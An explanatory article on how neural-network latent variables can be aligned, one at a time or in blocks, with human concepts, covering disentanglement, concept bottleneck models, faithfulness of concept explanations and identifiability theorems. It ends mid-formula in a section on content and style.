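# Block-structured alignment between learned latent variables and human concepts

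## Learned variables, human concepts and the problem of naming them

Block-structured alignment is a match between the internal variables that a neural network computes and the concepts that a person uses to describe the same data. Each group of variables reflects one group of concepts and nothing else, and the person can anticipate how the variables will change when the concepts do. This matters because many explanations of a network's decisions are now given in terms of concepts (the model graded the arthritis as severe because it detected a bone spur). Such an explanation is misleading if the variable labelled "bone spur" tracks something else.

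The subject draws on explainable AI and causal representation learning. Explainable AI tries to make the behaviour of models understandable to people. Causal representation learning, as *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes it, aims to turn low-level data such as pixels into high-level variables that support statements about cause and effect. "Alignment" here refers to the relation between learned variables and human concepts, not to whether an AI system's goals agree with human values.

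### One picture, three descriptions

A small picture of a single shape on a black background can be described by the shape's position, size and colour. Researchers often use such pictures from *dSprites*, an image set that Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released for testing how well a model recovers the properties behind an image. It contains 737,280 images of 64 by 64 pixels, one for every combination of three shapes (square, ellipse, heart), six sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones. Colour is also listed as a property, but every shape is white. The companion *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains 480,000 images in which the floor, the wall and the object each have ten possible hues.

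Position, size and colour are the picture's generative factors, meaning properties of the world, or here of the drawing program, that help cause the pixels. An encoder is the part of a neural network that turns the 4,096 pixel values into a much shorter list of numbers, say ten. Each number is a latent variable, which the model computes from its input and which is not itself in the data. Together, the ten numbers are the model's representation of the picture.

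A common way to train the encoder, without specifying what its ten numbers should stand for, is to pair it with a decoder that rebuilds the picture from them. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt picture is close to the original. This does very little to determine what each number represents, as Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*. Write E for the encoder and D for the decoder, and let g be any reversible transformation of the latent variables. If the encoder applies g as its last step and the decoder undoes it as its first, the output is the same, because D(g⁻¹(g(E(x)))) = D(E(x)). So one network may represent size with a single variable while another, just as accurate, spreads size and colour across all ten.

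A human concept is a property that a particular person recognises and can name. Concepts generally differ from generative factors, although treating them as the same causes few problems for dSprites. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat the person as a second observer of the picture, who maps it to concepts while the machine maps it to latent variables. A colour-blind observer cannot tell certain wavelengths apart, although those wavelengths help cause the image. Most people who eat apples could not describe the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, which are generative factors, but nearly all of them have the concept "red" because it is useful to them. Concepts also vary between people, so "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation to a doctor but meaningless to the patient. A representation is therefore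 aligned with a particular person, and labels from a public dataset may not mean what that person means by the same words.

### Naming by turning knobs

Latent variables come without names, so people have to name them. Marconato and colleagues compare the process to giving a person a set of knobs, each controlling one property of a picture, and a display of the latent variables. When the person turns the size knob, the shape grows and the fourth variable increases, while the other nine don't change. The person labels the fourth variable "size" and goes on to the next knob. Real experiments rarely have knobs, so researchers collect or construct images with known concepts, run them through the encoder and look for the variable that matches each concept.

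Naming can fail because the variables mix concepts. Suppose the size knob moves the fourth and seventh variables, and the colour knob also moves the seventh. No single word fits the seventh. Two variables that respond only to size, however, can both be named "size". Suter and colleagues mention a network that stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which may even be the more natural description. Mixing can also be harmless when it stays within a group of concepts that the person is happy to treat as one. For example, two variables that each blend horizontal and vertical position can share the label "position". The word "block" means that mixing within such a group is allowed.

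Naming a latent variable can also fail when the variable responds to only one concept. The table gives invented values for three latent variables at each of the six dSprites sizes. All three respond to size alone.

| Size | Variable A | Variable B | Variable C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | −0.9 | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
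| 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 1.0 |

Variable A is easy to name and use. Variable C has the same reading for the smallest shape and the largest, so some of the information is lost. Variable B has a different reading for every size, so a computer with a lookup table could recover the size without error, but a person who had seen five of the readings could not guess the sixth. To exclude cases like B and C, Marconato and colleagues require both separation and a map from concept to variable that is simple enough to follow.

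### Setting a value and seeing a value

The theory depends on the difference between setting a variable and watching it change by itself. Its standard tool is the structural causal model, which gives each variable Xᵢ a rule of the form Xᵢ ← fᵢ(Paᵢ, Nᵢ), where Paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes and Nᵢ for random noise. Applying the rules in order from causes to effects produces data. An intervention, written do(Xᵢ ← x), replaces the rule for Xᵢ with the constant x and leaves all the other rules unchanged.

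Suter and colleagues give the example of objects from 3D printers that can make certain shapes only in certain colours. Suppose one printer makes red hearts and another makes blue squares. Colour then predicts shape perfectly, since every red object is a heart. But painting a blue square red does not change its shape. In symbols, p(shape | colour = red) differs from p(shape), while p(shape | do(colour ← red)) equals p(shape). Colour and shape are correlated because they share a cause, the printer, but each can still be changed independently of the other.

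The word "disentangled" has two uses in this literature. Applied to factors, it means that setting some of them does not change the others, even if they are correlated in the data. Colour and shape in the printer example are disentangled in this sense. Applied to a representation, it means that each latent variable responds to at most one generative factor. If that factor is held fixed, setting all the others to new values does not change the latent variable. An encoder can produce an entangled representation of a picture whose factors are disentangled.

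Earlier work had already loosened the demand for one variable per factor. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) defined disentanglement in terms of transformations, at a time when the field had no agreed definition. In their example, an object moves about a grid and changes colour. A representation is disentangled if it splits into parts and each kind of change affects only its own part. The colour part may have three dimensions (red, green, blue) or one (hue), and the axes of the position part may point in any direction. Some parts cannot be split further. The three rotation angles of a solid object have to stay together, because turning it by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from the same two turns in reverse order.

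Encoders have trouble separating correlated factors, even when the factors can vary independently. Foot length and body height, for example, rise together across a population, though a tall person can have small feet. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on image sets with correlations of this kind. In one image set, they correlated an object's size with its viewing angle. When the correlation was strong, models trained without labels typically used two latent variables for the pair, but one captured size and angle rising together and the other captured departures from that pattern, so neither could accurately be named "size" or "viewing angle". The average entanglement score for the pair was 0.38 at the strongest correlation, compared with 0.08 at no correlation.

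This happens because these models assume that their latent variables are statistically independent. If the true factors are correlated, a disentangled model under that assumption generates combinations that the data lack, so it fits the data worse than an entangled one. However, Träuble and colleagues were able to correct the two variables after training with only 100 labels, which reduced the score to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect separation. Some newer methods drop the independence assumption. The one in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) requires only that factors from different images recombine into a valid image. When up to three pairs of factors were correlated, its score on a common measure of disentanglement fell from 0.84 to about 0.80, a drop smaller than the spread between training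 runs.

### Content and style

The coarsest useful grouping has two blocks. Many image models learn from pairs of altered copies of one picture, which a program makes by cropping, flipping or recolouring it. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) uses "content" for the factors that every copy shares and "style" for the factors that may change between copies. The choice of alterations therefore determines which factors belong to each block. If the program recolours and resizes the shape but never moves it, position is content, and colour and size are style. Factors inside a block may depend on one another, and content may influence style (hearts might tend to be red), but style may not influence content.

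Marconato and colleagues treat the separation of content from style as a special case of disentanglement. A representation separates the two if some group of its latent variables does not change when the style changes and the content stays fixed. The remaining variables may depend on both content and style. The condition also does not restrict how the variables in the group encode the content, so a person could safely label the group as a whole and still be unable to name any single variable in it.

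### Concepts built in and concepts extracted afterwards

The naming problem differs depending on when the concepts enter the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced them during training. Their network first predicts a list of concepts that people have specified, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space in a knee X-ray, and then predicts the severity of arthritis from that list alone. This reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. The best bottleneck versions had an average error of 0.418 on the X-ray grades, against 0.441 for a standard network. In identifying bird species from 112 attributes, the best bottleneck version misidentified 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for the standard network.

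A radiologist can overrule such a model by changing its value for "bone spur" and seeing what happens to the grade. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention too, and note that it changes the model's prediction of the concept, not the concept in reality. The knobs instead change the picture, and the person watches the latent variables. Editing a variable in the middle of the network gives sensible results only if the variable already represents the concept it is labeled with.

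A bottleneck requires somebody to choose the concepts in advance, traditionally a complete set of them, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Post-hoc methods leave a finished network unchanged and look for concepts in its activations, the values of its internal units. In TCAV, one such method, the user supplies pictures with and without a concept, fits a linear classifier that tells their activations apart, and takes the classifier's weights as the direction of that concept. Other methods need no labels. They break the activations down into recurring components, and a person tries to name each component by looking at typical images for it.

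Some recent systems combine the two approaches. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extract concepts from an ordinary trained network, use a multimodal language model to name them, and build a bottleneck from the result. They do this because concepts chosen beforehand may be useless for the task or impossible to learn from the data. But the person reading the explanation may use the words differently from the language model that chose them.

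### Alignment with a person, faithfulness to the network

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) call an explanation interpretable if people can understand it and faithful if it reflects the model's internal computation. An explanation can be interpretable without being faithful. Alignment is part of interpretability because it concerns whether a variable means the same thing as a person's concept of the same name.

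Faithfulness is the weak point of after-the-fact explainers. Many of them compress a network's activations into concepts and then rebuild the activations from those concepts. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, show that the explanation then describes a substitute network that runs on the rebuilt activations and may give different outputs from the original. The difference is small when the rebuilding is accurate and the rest of the network does not magnify errors. Kumar and Ahuja checked whether measures of faithfulness give worse scores to explanations made from random concepts. Earlier measures did not, and under a measure that did, many visually compelling explanations from such methods turned out to be unfaithful. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, add that many of these methods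 presuppose concepts of a certain kind, for instance ones that fit human expectations, and so assume alignment without testing for it.

Everything a bottleneck model uses for its decision passes through the listed concepts, so an explanation in terms of them leaves nothing out. But the variables may not match their labels. For example, a variable called "size" may also carry information about position, a fault known as concept leakage.

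A bottleneck can support accurate predictions even when its variables do not represent the concepts they are named after. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied bottlenecks added to an already trained network. They replaced the concepts with random combinations of the network's activations, and accuracy stayed competitive. With enough random combinations, the final classifier can recover the original activations and use those to classify, regardless of how the bottleneck's variables are named. The paper calls a bottleneck "faithful" when its variables recover the intended concepts, which is much closer to what Marconato and colleagues call alignment.

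## Definitions of alignment, for single variables and for blocks

A latent variable should be named after a concept only if it responds to that concept alone, and in a way that a person can follow. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso define alignment by these two requirements, first for single variables and then for blocks. Both definitions concern an alignment map α from the generative factors to the latent variables, which describes how the latent variables change when a person sets the factors.

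A setting g of the factors produces pictures, and the encoder maps each picture x to latent variables M. Averaging over the pictures that g can produce gives p(M | g) = E[p(M | x)]. A single g gives a spread of values for M because different pictures can share the same factors and some encoders add randomness.

### One latent variable, one factor

Some factors mean nothing to the person, and some latent variables may serve only to rebuild the picture. The definition places no demands on those latent variables. The others are aligned with the understandable factors if each of them, Mⱼ, has the form

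Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ).

Here π(j) is the index of the factor that Mⱼ reflects, μⱼ is the function that turns this factor into a reading, and Nⱼ is independent random noise. Two conditions apply:

- D1: every understandable factor has at least one latent variable, and Mⱼ does not change while its own factor stays fixed, even if somebody sets all the other factors to new values.
- D2: averaged over the noise, Mⱼ either always rises when its factor rises or always falls.

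D1 excludes a variable that blends colour with shape, or colour with something the person has no word for. D2 means that once a person has seen which way the reading moves, they can rely on it to move that way again. Copying, reordering and rescaling the factors all satisfy both conditions, as does a curved function that always rises, such as a logarithm. In the earlier table of invented readings for the six dSprites sizes, Variable A satisfies both conditions, but Variables B and C fail D2 because their readings go up and down. They still satisfy D1.

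The same definition works when a person's own concepts replace the generative factors, or when concepts extracted by a post-hoc explainer replace the network's latent variables. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) has a condition close to D2, in which a model's concept is aligned with a person's if the two change in the same direction, by any amount. A variable that falls steadily as objects grow would satisfy D2 but not this condition.

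Marconato, Passerini and Teso first defined alignment without the noise term, in *GlanceNets* (2022). When a reviewer asked what the noise was for, they replied, in the published peer review of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, that the map a network learns from inputs to concepts is never exact, so the definition constrains only its average. It therefore constrains single readings only weakly. For example, variable A averages −1.2 at size 0.5 and −0.9 at size 0.6. If each reading has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the smaller shape gets the higher reading about one time in three.

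Aligned variables are also much easier to name. Suppose that a person has ten yes-or-no concepts and that the latent variables scramble them reversibly. Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching the variables to the concepts may then take up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, labelled examples. If the variables are aligned, about ten interventions are enough, because intervening on a concept identifies the variable that matches it.

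D2 assumes that a factor's values have an order, as sizes do. Shapes such as squares and ellipses have no such order, and orientation repeats after a full turn. An encoder that stores an angle as its cosine and sine satisfies D1 but fails D2, because the cosine falls for half the turn and rises for the other half.

### Why separation is not enough

Proposition 1 of the paper states that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement. To prove this, Marconato and colleagues need a numerical test of disentanglement, and they adapt one from Suter and colleagues. The test, EMPIDA, compares the distribution of a latent variable in two situations: after somebody sets factor Gᵢ to a value gᵢ, and after somebody sets Gᵢ to gᵢ and all the other factors to chosen values as well. If d measures the difference between two distributions, and G₋ᵢ stands for all the factors except Gᵢ, then

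EMPIDA(Gᵢ, Mⱼ) = E_gᵢ [ max_g₋ᵢ d( p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ ← gᵢ)), p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ ← gᵢ, G₋ᵢ ← g₋ᵢ)) ) ].

The maximum corresponds to the most disruptive setting of the other factors. A representation is disentangled if every latent variable has some factor for which this score is zero.

The definition holds exactly when the score is zero. If Mⱼ is a function of one factor Gᵢ and independent noise, fixing Gᵢ fixes the distribution of Mⱼ, so the two distributions are the same and the score is zero. Conversely, if the score is zero, even the most disruptive setting of the other factors has no effect. The distribution of Mⱼ then depends only on Gᵢ, so Mⱼ can be written as a function of Gᵢ and independent noise.

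Strictly, this covers only the second half of D1, because D1 also requires a latent variable for every understandable factor. An encoder whose single latent variable tracks size scores zero and counts as disentangled, even though it has no variable for colour.

Disentanglement does not restrict the function μⱼ, so two shapes of nearly the same size can give very different readings. For example, if size runs from 0 to 1, μⱼ could divide this range into ten equal pieces and reorder them. It could do this by tripling the first decimal digit and keeping the last digit of the result, so that 3 becomes 9 and 4 becomes 2. A shape of size 0.39 would then give a reading of 0.99, and a shape of size 0.41 would give 0.21.

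No other factor affects this variable, so it is perfectly disentangled, and like Variable B it has a different reading for every size. But when a person moves the size knob from 0.39 to 0.41, the reading drops sharply, and they could not have predicted this from the earlier readings. A patient person might learn the pattern with ten pieces, but with a million the readings would look random. D2 excludes all such shuffles, which is why alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement.

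### From variables to blocks

The single-variable definition excludes some representations that people can easily use. For example, an encoder may store shape in three variables using one-hot encoding, with (1, 0, 0) for a square, (0, 1, 0) for an ellipse and (0, 0, 1) for a heart. No single variable rises or falls with "shape", but anybody can learn to read the three together. The block definition (Definition 8) therefore assigns concept names to groups of variables rather than to single variables.

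It divides the interpretable latent variables into blocks that do not overlap, and it requires that each block B have the form

M_B = μ_B(G_Π(B), N_B).

This is the earlier formula with groups in place of single variables: Π(B) is now a whole block of factors, and μ_B may mix the factors in it freely. The two conditions become:

- D1: the understandable factors also divide into blocks that do not overlap, and Π assigns exactly one of these to each block of latent variables. Marconato and colleagues call this block-wise disentanglement.
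- D2: each map μ_B is simulatable and, averaged over the noise, invertible. For continuous variables it has to be a diffeomorphism, so that both the map and its inverse are smooth.

Invertibility means that the values of a block's factors can be recovered from the block's average readings. One-hot encoding is invertible, and so is encoding an orientation as its cosine and sine. The cosine is zero at both 90 and 270 degrees, but the sine is 1 at 90 and −1 at 270, so the two together determine the orientation.

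Read literally, the block definition is looser than the single-variable one in that it does not require every block of factors to have a block of latent variables. An encoder that ignored colour could therefore still satisfy it. The block definition also permits concepts in different blocks to cause one another.

### Position as distance and angle

Marconato and colleagues introduce blocks for cases such as polar coordinates. Suppose an encoder has three latent variables. Two store the object's position (x, y) as its distance r from a fixed origin and its angle θ above the horizontal, and the third stores size as Variable A does. In the table, the object starts at x = 3, y = 4 with size 0.8, and one of these values changes at a time.

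| Knob turned | Distance r | Angle θ | Size variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0 | 53° | 0.2 |
| x from 3 to 6 | 7.2 | 34° | 0.2 |
| y from 4 to 8 | 8.5 | 69° | 0.2 |
| size from 0.8 to 1.0 | 5.0 | 53° | 1.1 |

D1 does not hold for the individual variables. The distance changes with x even if y is fixed, and with y even if x is fixed, so fixing a single factor does not make the distance independent of the other. The same is true of the angle. This encoder would therefore score lower on a disentanglement measure that assumes one factor per variable.

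D1 holds when applied to blocks. The factors form the blocks {x, y} and {size}, and the latent variables form the blocks {r, θ} and {size variable}. Changing size while x and y are fixed does not change r or θ, and changing position does not change the size variable. The map from (x, y) to (r, θ) is also invertible, since x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ.

Someone who knows polar coordinates can predict every row of the table, but someone who doesn't would have more trouble, because the direction of the effect depends on where the object is. Moving the object right from (3, 4) increases its distance from the origin. Moving it right from (−3, 4) decreases the distance from 5 to 4 at (0, 4), then increases it again. So the rule for single variables, that a reading must always rise or always fall, cannot simply carry over to blocks. The block definition uses the word "simulatable" instead.

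### What a person can follow

For a block with one continuous factor and one latent variable, invertibility already does most of the work. A continuous invertible function on an interval cannot shuffle the number line, so it has to rise throughout or fall throughout. (The two definitions still differ slightly. M = G³ always rises, but its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero and therefore not smooth there.)

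In two dimensions this protection disappears. For example, a map can rotate every position around the centre of the picture by 10r² radians, where r is the distance from the centre. The map is smooth, and rotating every point back by the same angle undoes it smoothly, so it is a diffeomorphism. But two positions on the same line from the centre, at distances 3 and 3.05, end up on almost opposite sides because their rotations differ by about 173 degrees. Only the requirement of simulatability excludes this map, because no person could follow it.

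The definition does not specify which maps are simulatable. Marconato and colleagues write that nobody can tell in advance, because this depends on the person's knowledge and cognitive limits. The September 2023 preprint of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* adds that user studies can determine this in practice.

D2 also has to limit what may go into a block. Otherwise, a researcher could put all the understandable factors into one block and all the interpretable latent variables into another, and D1 would permit any amount of mixing among them. Marconato and colleagues argue that simulatability prevents this, because a person can follow the map only if the variables in a block are "semantically compatible". "Nose shape" and "sky colour" are not compatible, because a person could hardly work out how the two had been mixed.

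Semantic compatibility has no formal definition either, and in both the preprint and the published version it depends on facts about people that the mathematics does not supply. The preprint of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* calls it "fundamentally a psychological issue". When a reviewer asked for a supporting reference, the authors removed the claim and replied that it was not central to their message. The published version of November 2023 keeps the nose and sky examples but omits the remarks about psychology and user studies.

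The paper's examples show how hard it is to distinguish compatible mixtures from incompatible ones mathematically. Its example of a compatible mixture rotates and shifts the coordinates, then rescales each one. After a 30-degree rotation, moving an object one unit to the right adds 0.87 to one variable and 0.5 to the other, wherever the object started. The paper's counterexample is a conformal map of an object's position, which is invertible but "may not be simple at all to simulate". A conformal map preserves the angles at which lines cross, so a tiny square remains a square, although it may turn and change size.

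But some conformal maps are easy to follow. Rotations and shifts are conformal, and so is rescaling both coordinates by the same amount. Polar coordinates also become conformal if the encoder stores the logarithm of the distance instead of the distance itself (with the angle in radians). The move from (3, 4) to (6, 4) then changes the readings from (1.61, 0.93) to (1.98, 0.59). The logarithm is an increasing function, so applying it to a single variable is harmless under D2. If polar coordinates are acceptable, their logarithmic version should be nearly as acceptable, and conformality is then a poor guide to whether a person can follow a map.

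Polar coordinates also break the paper's smoothness requirement. The angle has no value at the origin, so no smooth map exists there. The angle also jumps when an object crosses the horizontal axis to the right of the origin, from about 1 degree at (5, 0.1) to about 359 degrees at (5, −0.1). Noise makes this worse because the definition uses averages. If half the readings for an object on that axis are 1 degree and half are 359, the average is 180 degrees, which is the opposite direction.

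The problem is smaller if the origin is a corner of the picture, because the angle then stays between 0 and 90 degrees and is undefined only at the corner. If the origin is in the centre, storing the angle as a cosine and a sine removes the jump, but the angle is still undefined at the origin. The polar example therefore satisfies the definition only over part of the picture.

### Is alignment sufficient, and is it necessary?

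Marconato and colleagues allow the definition to be restricted to part of the range. They say perfect alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for a person to understand a machine's concepts.

Alignment is not sufficient because a person can misread an explanation made of perfectly aligned concepts, through inattention, confusion or too much information at once. How an explanation is presented matters about as much as what it contains, but the paper does not cover interface design.

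Approximate alignment is usually enough, just as people often understand each other without agreeing exactly on what their words mean. The paper sets no general limit on how much misalignment is tolerable and leaves that to each application. Alignment also need not hold for every concept or every value. If a model classifies apples as ripe or unripe, only the concepts that appear in its explanations have to be aligned, and perhaps only for some of their values, such as red but not blue.

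A reviewer of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* asked whether communication is impossible without alignment. The authors replied that alignment guarantees understanding for every message the two sides could exchange, so a smaller set of messages needs less alignment. Without alignment, a machine's "red" might mean red for some inputs and purple for others, and the person couldn't tell which. The reviewer also asked how the authors could be sure that people would match names to variables correctly. The authors replied that the procedure with the knobs is "purely hypothetical" and that alignment is a measurable substitute for it.

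Another reviewer doubted that the definition could be used in practice, since researchers usually cannot observe a person's concepts and so could not verify alignment with them. The authors answered that people can label examples with their own concepts, although this is expensive and therefore uncommon. This answer is convincing for single variables, where D1 and D2 both refer to quantities that an experimenter can estimate. It is weaker for blocks, because labels can show whether a map is invertible but not whether the person who supplied them can understand the map. The reviewer recommended publication but still thought it "a rather strong claim" that the mathematics captures human subjectivity.

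### Alignment as translation

In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025), Barbiero, Marra and colleagues try to define interpretability more simply. They start from a translation from the machine's variables to the person's, the opposite direction to α. Like π, this translation assigns each machine variable to one human variable and leaves no human variable out.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, build a full definition on this idea. Let m be the model, h the person's own reasoning and τ the translation. The model is interpretable to the person if

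τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

for every input x. In words, it should make no difference whether the model decides and somebody translates the answer, or somebody translates the input and the person decides. For example, a model may take two yes-or-no features and output 1 or 0. If the person reads the features as "one" and "red" and the output as "even", the person's own judgement about which numbers are even should match the model's output every time.

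The paper presents this definition as simpler than earlier formal ones, including that of Marconato and colleagues, because it makes fewer assumptions about structure and needs no generative factors or interventions. But checking it directly is impractical, because even a picture of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions. Checking the model's concepts instead of the pixels solves this problem, since ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations.

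Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of sentences together with the set of objects for which all the sentences are true, where each set determines the other. A translation of a concept is sound if it preserves the set of objects. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound because both words apply to the same things, but translating it as "unum" (one) is not.

In the polar example, this rule means that position can only be translated as a block, with both coordinates together. "x is 3" and "the distance is 5" are true of different objects, so neither can be soundly translated into the other. But "x is 3 and y is 4" is true of the same objects as "the distance is 5 and the angle is 53.13 degrees".

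However, soundness has no counterpart to D2. In the shuffled number line, "the size is 0.41" and "the reading is 0.21" are true of exactly the same shapes, so the translation is sound even though no person could anticipate the readings. Barbiero and colleagues accept a similar consequence, that every function is in principle interpretable given a suitable translation and person, though not every person will find it easy to understand.

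They also describe a model with swapped names, in which the variable "unum" (one) is on for zeros and "nulla" (none) is on for ones. A translation that sends "unum" to "zero" and "nulla" to "one" passes the test, so the test does not detect that the labels are misleading. They propose either training the model with a fixed translation or probing it afterwards and swapping the labels. D1 and D2 would not reject these variables either, since both definitions allow any reordering, but they do ensure that changing the variables' values exposes the swap.

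In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) restore a requirement that the person be able to follow the model. They propose four properties that an interpretable model should preserve. Two are the agreement between model and person described above and the soundness of translations. The third is that the model should compress its input to what the task needs. The fourth, structural invariance, is that it should belong to a class of models that the person can reason with.

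Their example is a model that gives a high probability when exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who thinks only in weighted sums cannot reproduce it, because if each input alone raises the student's score, both together raise it further, whereas the model's score falls. A researcher who can also imagine a correction that applies only when both inputs are on can reproduce the model exactly. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

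This gives "simulatable" a more definite meaning, but the paper takes the person's class of mental models as given, so someone still has to identify it. Barbiero and colleagues also apply the requirement to a different part of the network, the step from concepts to the decision, whereas Marconato and colleagues apply simulatability to the map from human concepts to latent variables.

The 2026 paper offers its four properties as a hypothesis. One objection it addresses is that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability will ever exist, because the right explanation depends on the user and the task. The authors respond that three of their four properties refer explicitly to a particular person, so a general definition can still give different results for different users. They also say that researchers can add properties if four are too few.

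The paper also gives "alignment" a different meaning. Barbiero and colleagues define it as Bayesian inversion, which means working backwards from observed results to the settings that probably produced them. Let Θ stand for the adjustable parameters of the part of the network that predicts concepts, and let c be the correct concept labels for inputs x. Alignment is then the calculation of

p(Θ | c, x) ∝ p(c | x, Θ) p(Θ),

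which favours the parameters whose predictions match the labels. Here alignment is something that a researcher does to a model, and its success depends on the labels. For Marconato and colleagues it is a property that the finished model has or lacks.

The two can disagree when concepts are correlated. Suppose all the labelled examples come from the two 3D printers described earlier, one making red hearts and the other blue squares. Parameters that detect hearts predict the label "red" just as well as parameters that detect redness, so the labels cannot be used to choose between them. D1 can distinguish them because it depends on what happens to the variable when somebody paints a heart blue.

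## Theorems on when blocks of latent variables can be recovered

Researchers who train a network on a fixed set of unlabelled pictures cannot control the factors, for example by painting a heart blue to see whether a latent variable tracks redness or hearts. They need another reason to believe that the network has separated the factors, and identifiability theorems can supply one. Such a theorem gives assumptions about the data and the training under which every model recovers the true factors up to some class of transformations.

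Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, define precisely what it means for factors to be identifiable up to a class of maps. Suppose that the true factors s produce each picture as x = f(s), and that a model with its own function f′ and latent variables s′ produces the same distribution of pictures. The map h = f′⁻¹ ∘ f then takes each setting of the factors to the latent variables that the model assigns to the same picture, so h is the alignment map α without noise. The factors are identifiable up to a class S if h belongs to S for every such model, and a theorem that proves this for a smaller class is stronger.

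The classic example is independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals by assuming that their sources are statistically independent. If the mixing is linear and at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, S contains only reorderings and rescalings, which D1 and D2 both allow.

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the general formulas for single variables and for blocks. With Z* for the true factors and Z for the learned variables, they are

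Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j)) and Z_B(k) = Ψ_k(Z*_B(π(k))).

ψ_j is an invertible function of one number, and Ψ_k is an invertible function of a whole block B. The block formula amounts to D1 for blocks plus half of D2. It guarantees that someone with the right formula could undo the mixing inside a block, but not that a person could anticipate that mixing.

### Why unlabelled pictures are not enough

A decoder can undo any reversible scrambling of the latent variables, so accurate reconstruction of pictures cannot show that a network has found the true factors. Scrambled factors can also be statistically independent, so training methods that encourage independence, as many do, are not guaranteed to find the true factors either. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that, for any two or more independent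 factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps make every latent variable depend on every factor while leaving the joint distribution unchanged.

This is easiest to see with Gaussian factors of equal spread, whose values form a round cloud that looks the same after rotation. For other distributions, *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows how to leave the distribution unchanged by stretching each factor until it is Gaussian, rotating, and then undoing the stretching.

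Suppose, for example, that size and brightness are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that the rotation is by 45 degrees. An object of size 0.9 and brightness 0.5 gets the readings 0.82 and 0.82. If the brightness rises to 0.9 and the size stays the same, the readings become 0.50 and 0.97. Changing brightness alone changes both readings, even though the readings are still independent and uniformly distributed over the whole collection of pictures.

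A training method that uses only the pictures cannot distinguish the scrambled variables from the true ones. Any representation it produces that is disentangled with respect to one set is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this result holds even for an infinite sample.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it does not rule out success on particular data. Real images may have structure that suits a well-chosen method. To look for signs of this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image sets. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

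Later theorems avoid the impossibility result by assuming more. Some restrict the function that produces pictures from factors. For example, Buchholz and colleagues proved that if this function is conformal, three or more independent factors (at most one of them Gaussian) are identifiable up to order, sign, a shift and one common rescaling. Conformality is a strong assumption for real cameras. The theorems about blocks mostly make extra assumptions about the data instead, such as that it contains pairs of related pictures or collections made under different conditions.

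### Groups of sources

Independent subspace analysis is the forerunner of these block theorems. Ordinary independent component analysis can separate the voices of people at a party if they talk independently, but people in conversation respond to one another. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* describes a party where several groups discuss unrelated topics, so the speech is independent between groups but not within them. The task is to recover each group as a whole.

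For linear mixing, *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* assumes signals already rescaled to have unit variance and no correlation. The groups can then be recovered except for their order and one orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection) within each.

Nonlinear mixing leaves more ambiguity than linear mixing. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) covers data in which some sources stand alone and others come in groups. Under its assumptions, each group is identifiable only up to an invertible map, which may distort the group's values nonlinearly as well as rotate them.

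### Pictures that share content

von Kügelgen and colleagues work with pairs of altered copies of one picture, which have the same content but may differ in style. They say that an encoder block-identifies the content c if its readings equal h(c) for some invertible function h. The readings then contain everything about the content and nothing about the style. Unlike independent subspace analysis, this allows the two blocks to depend on each other.

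The most practical of their theorems covers encoders trained without a decoder. Training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

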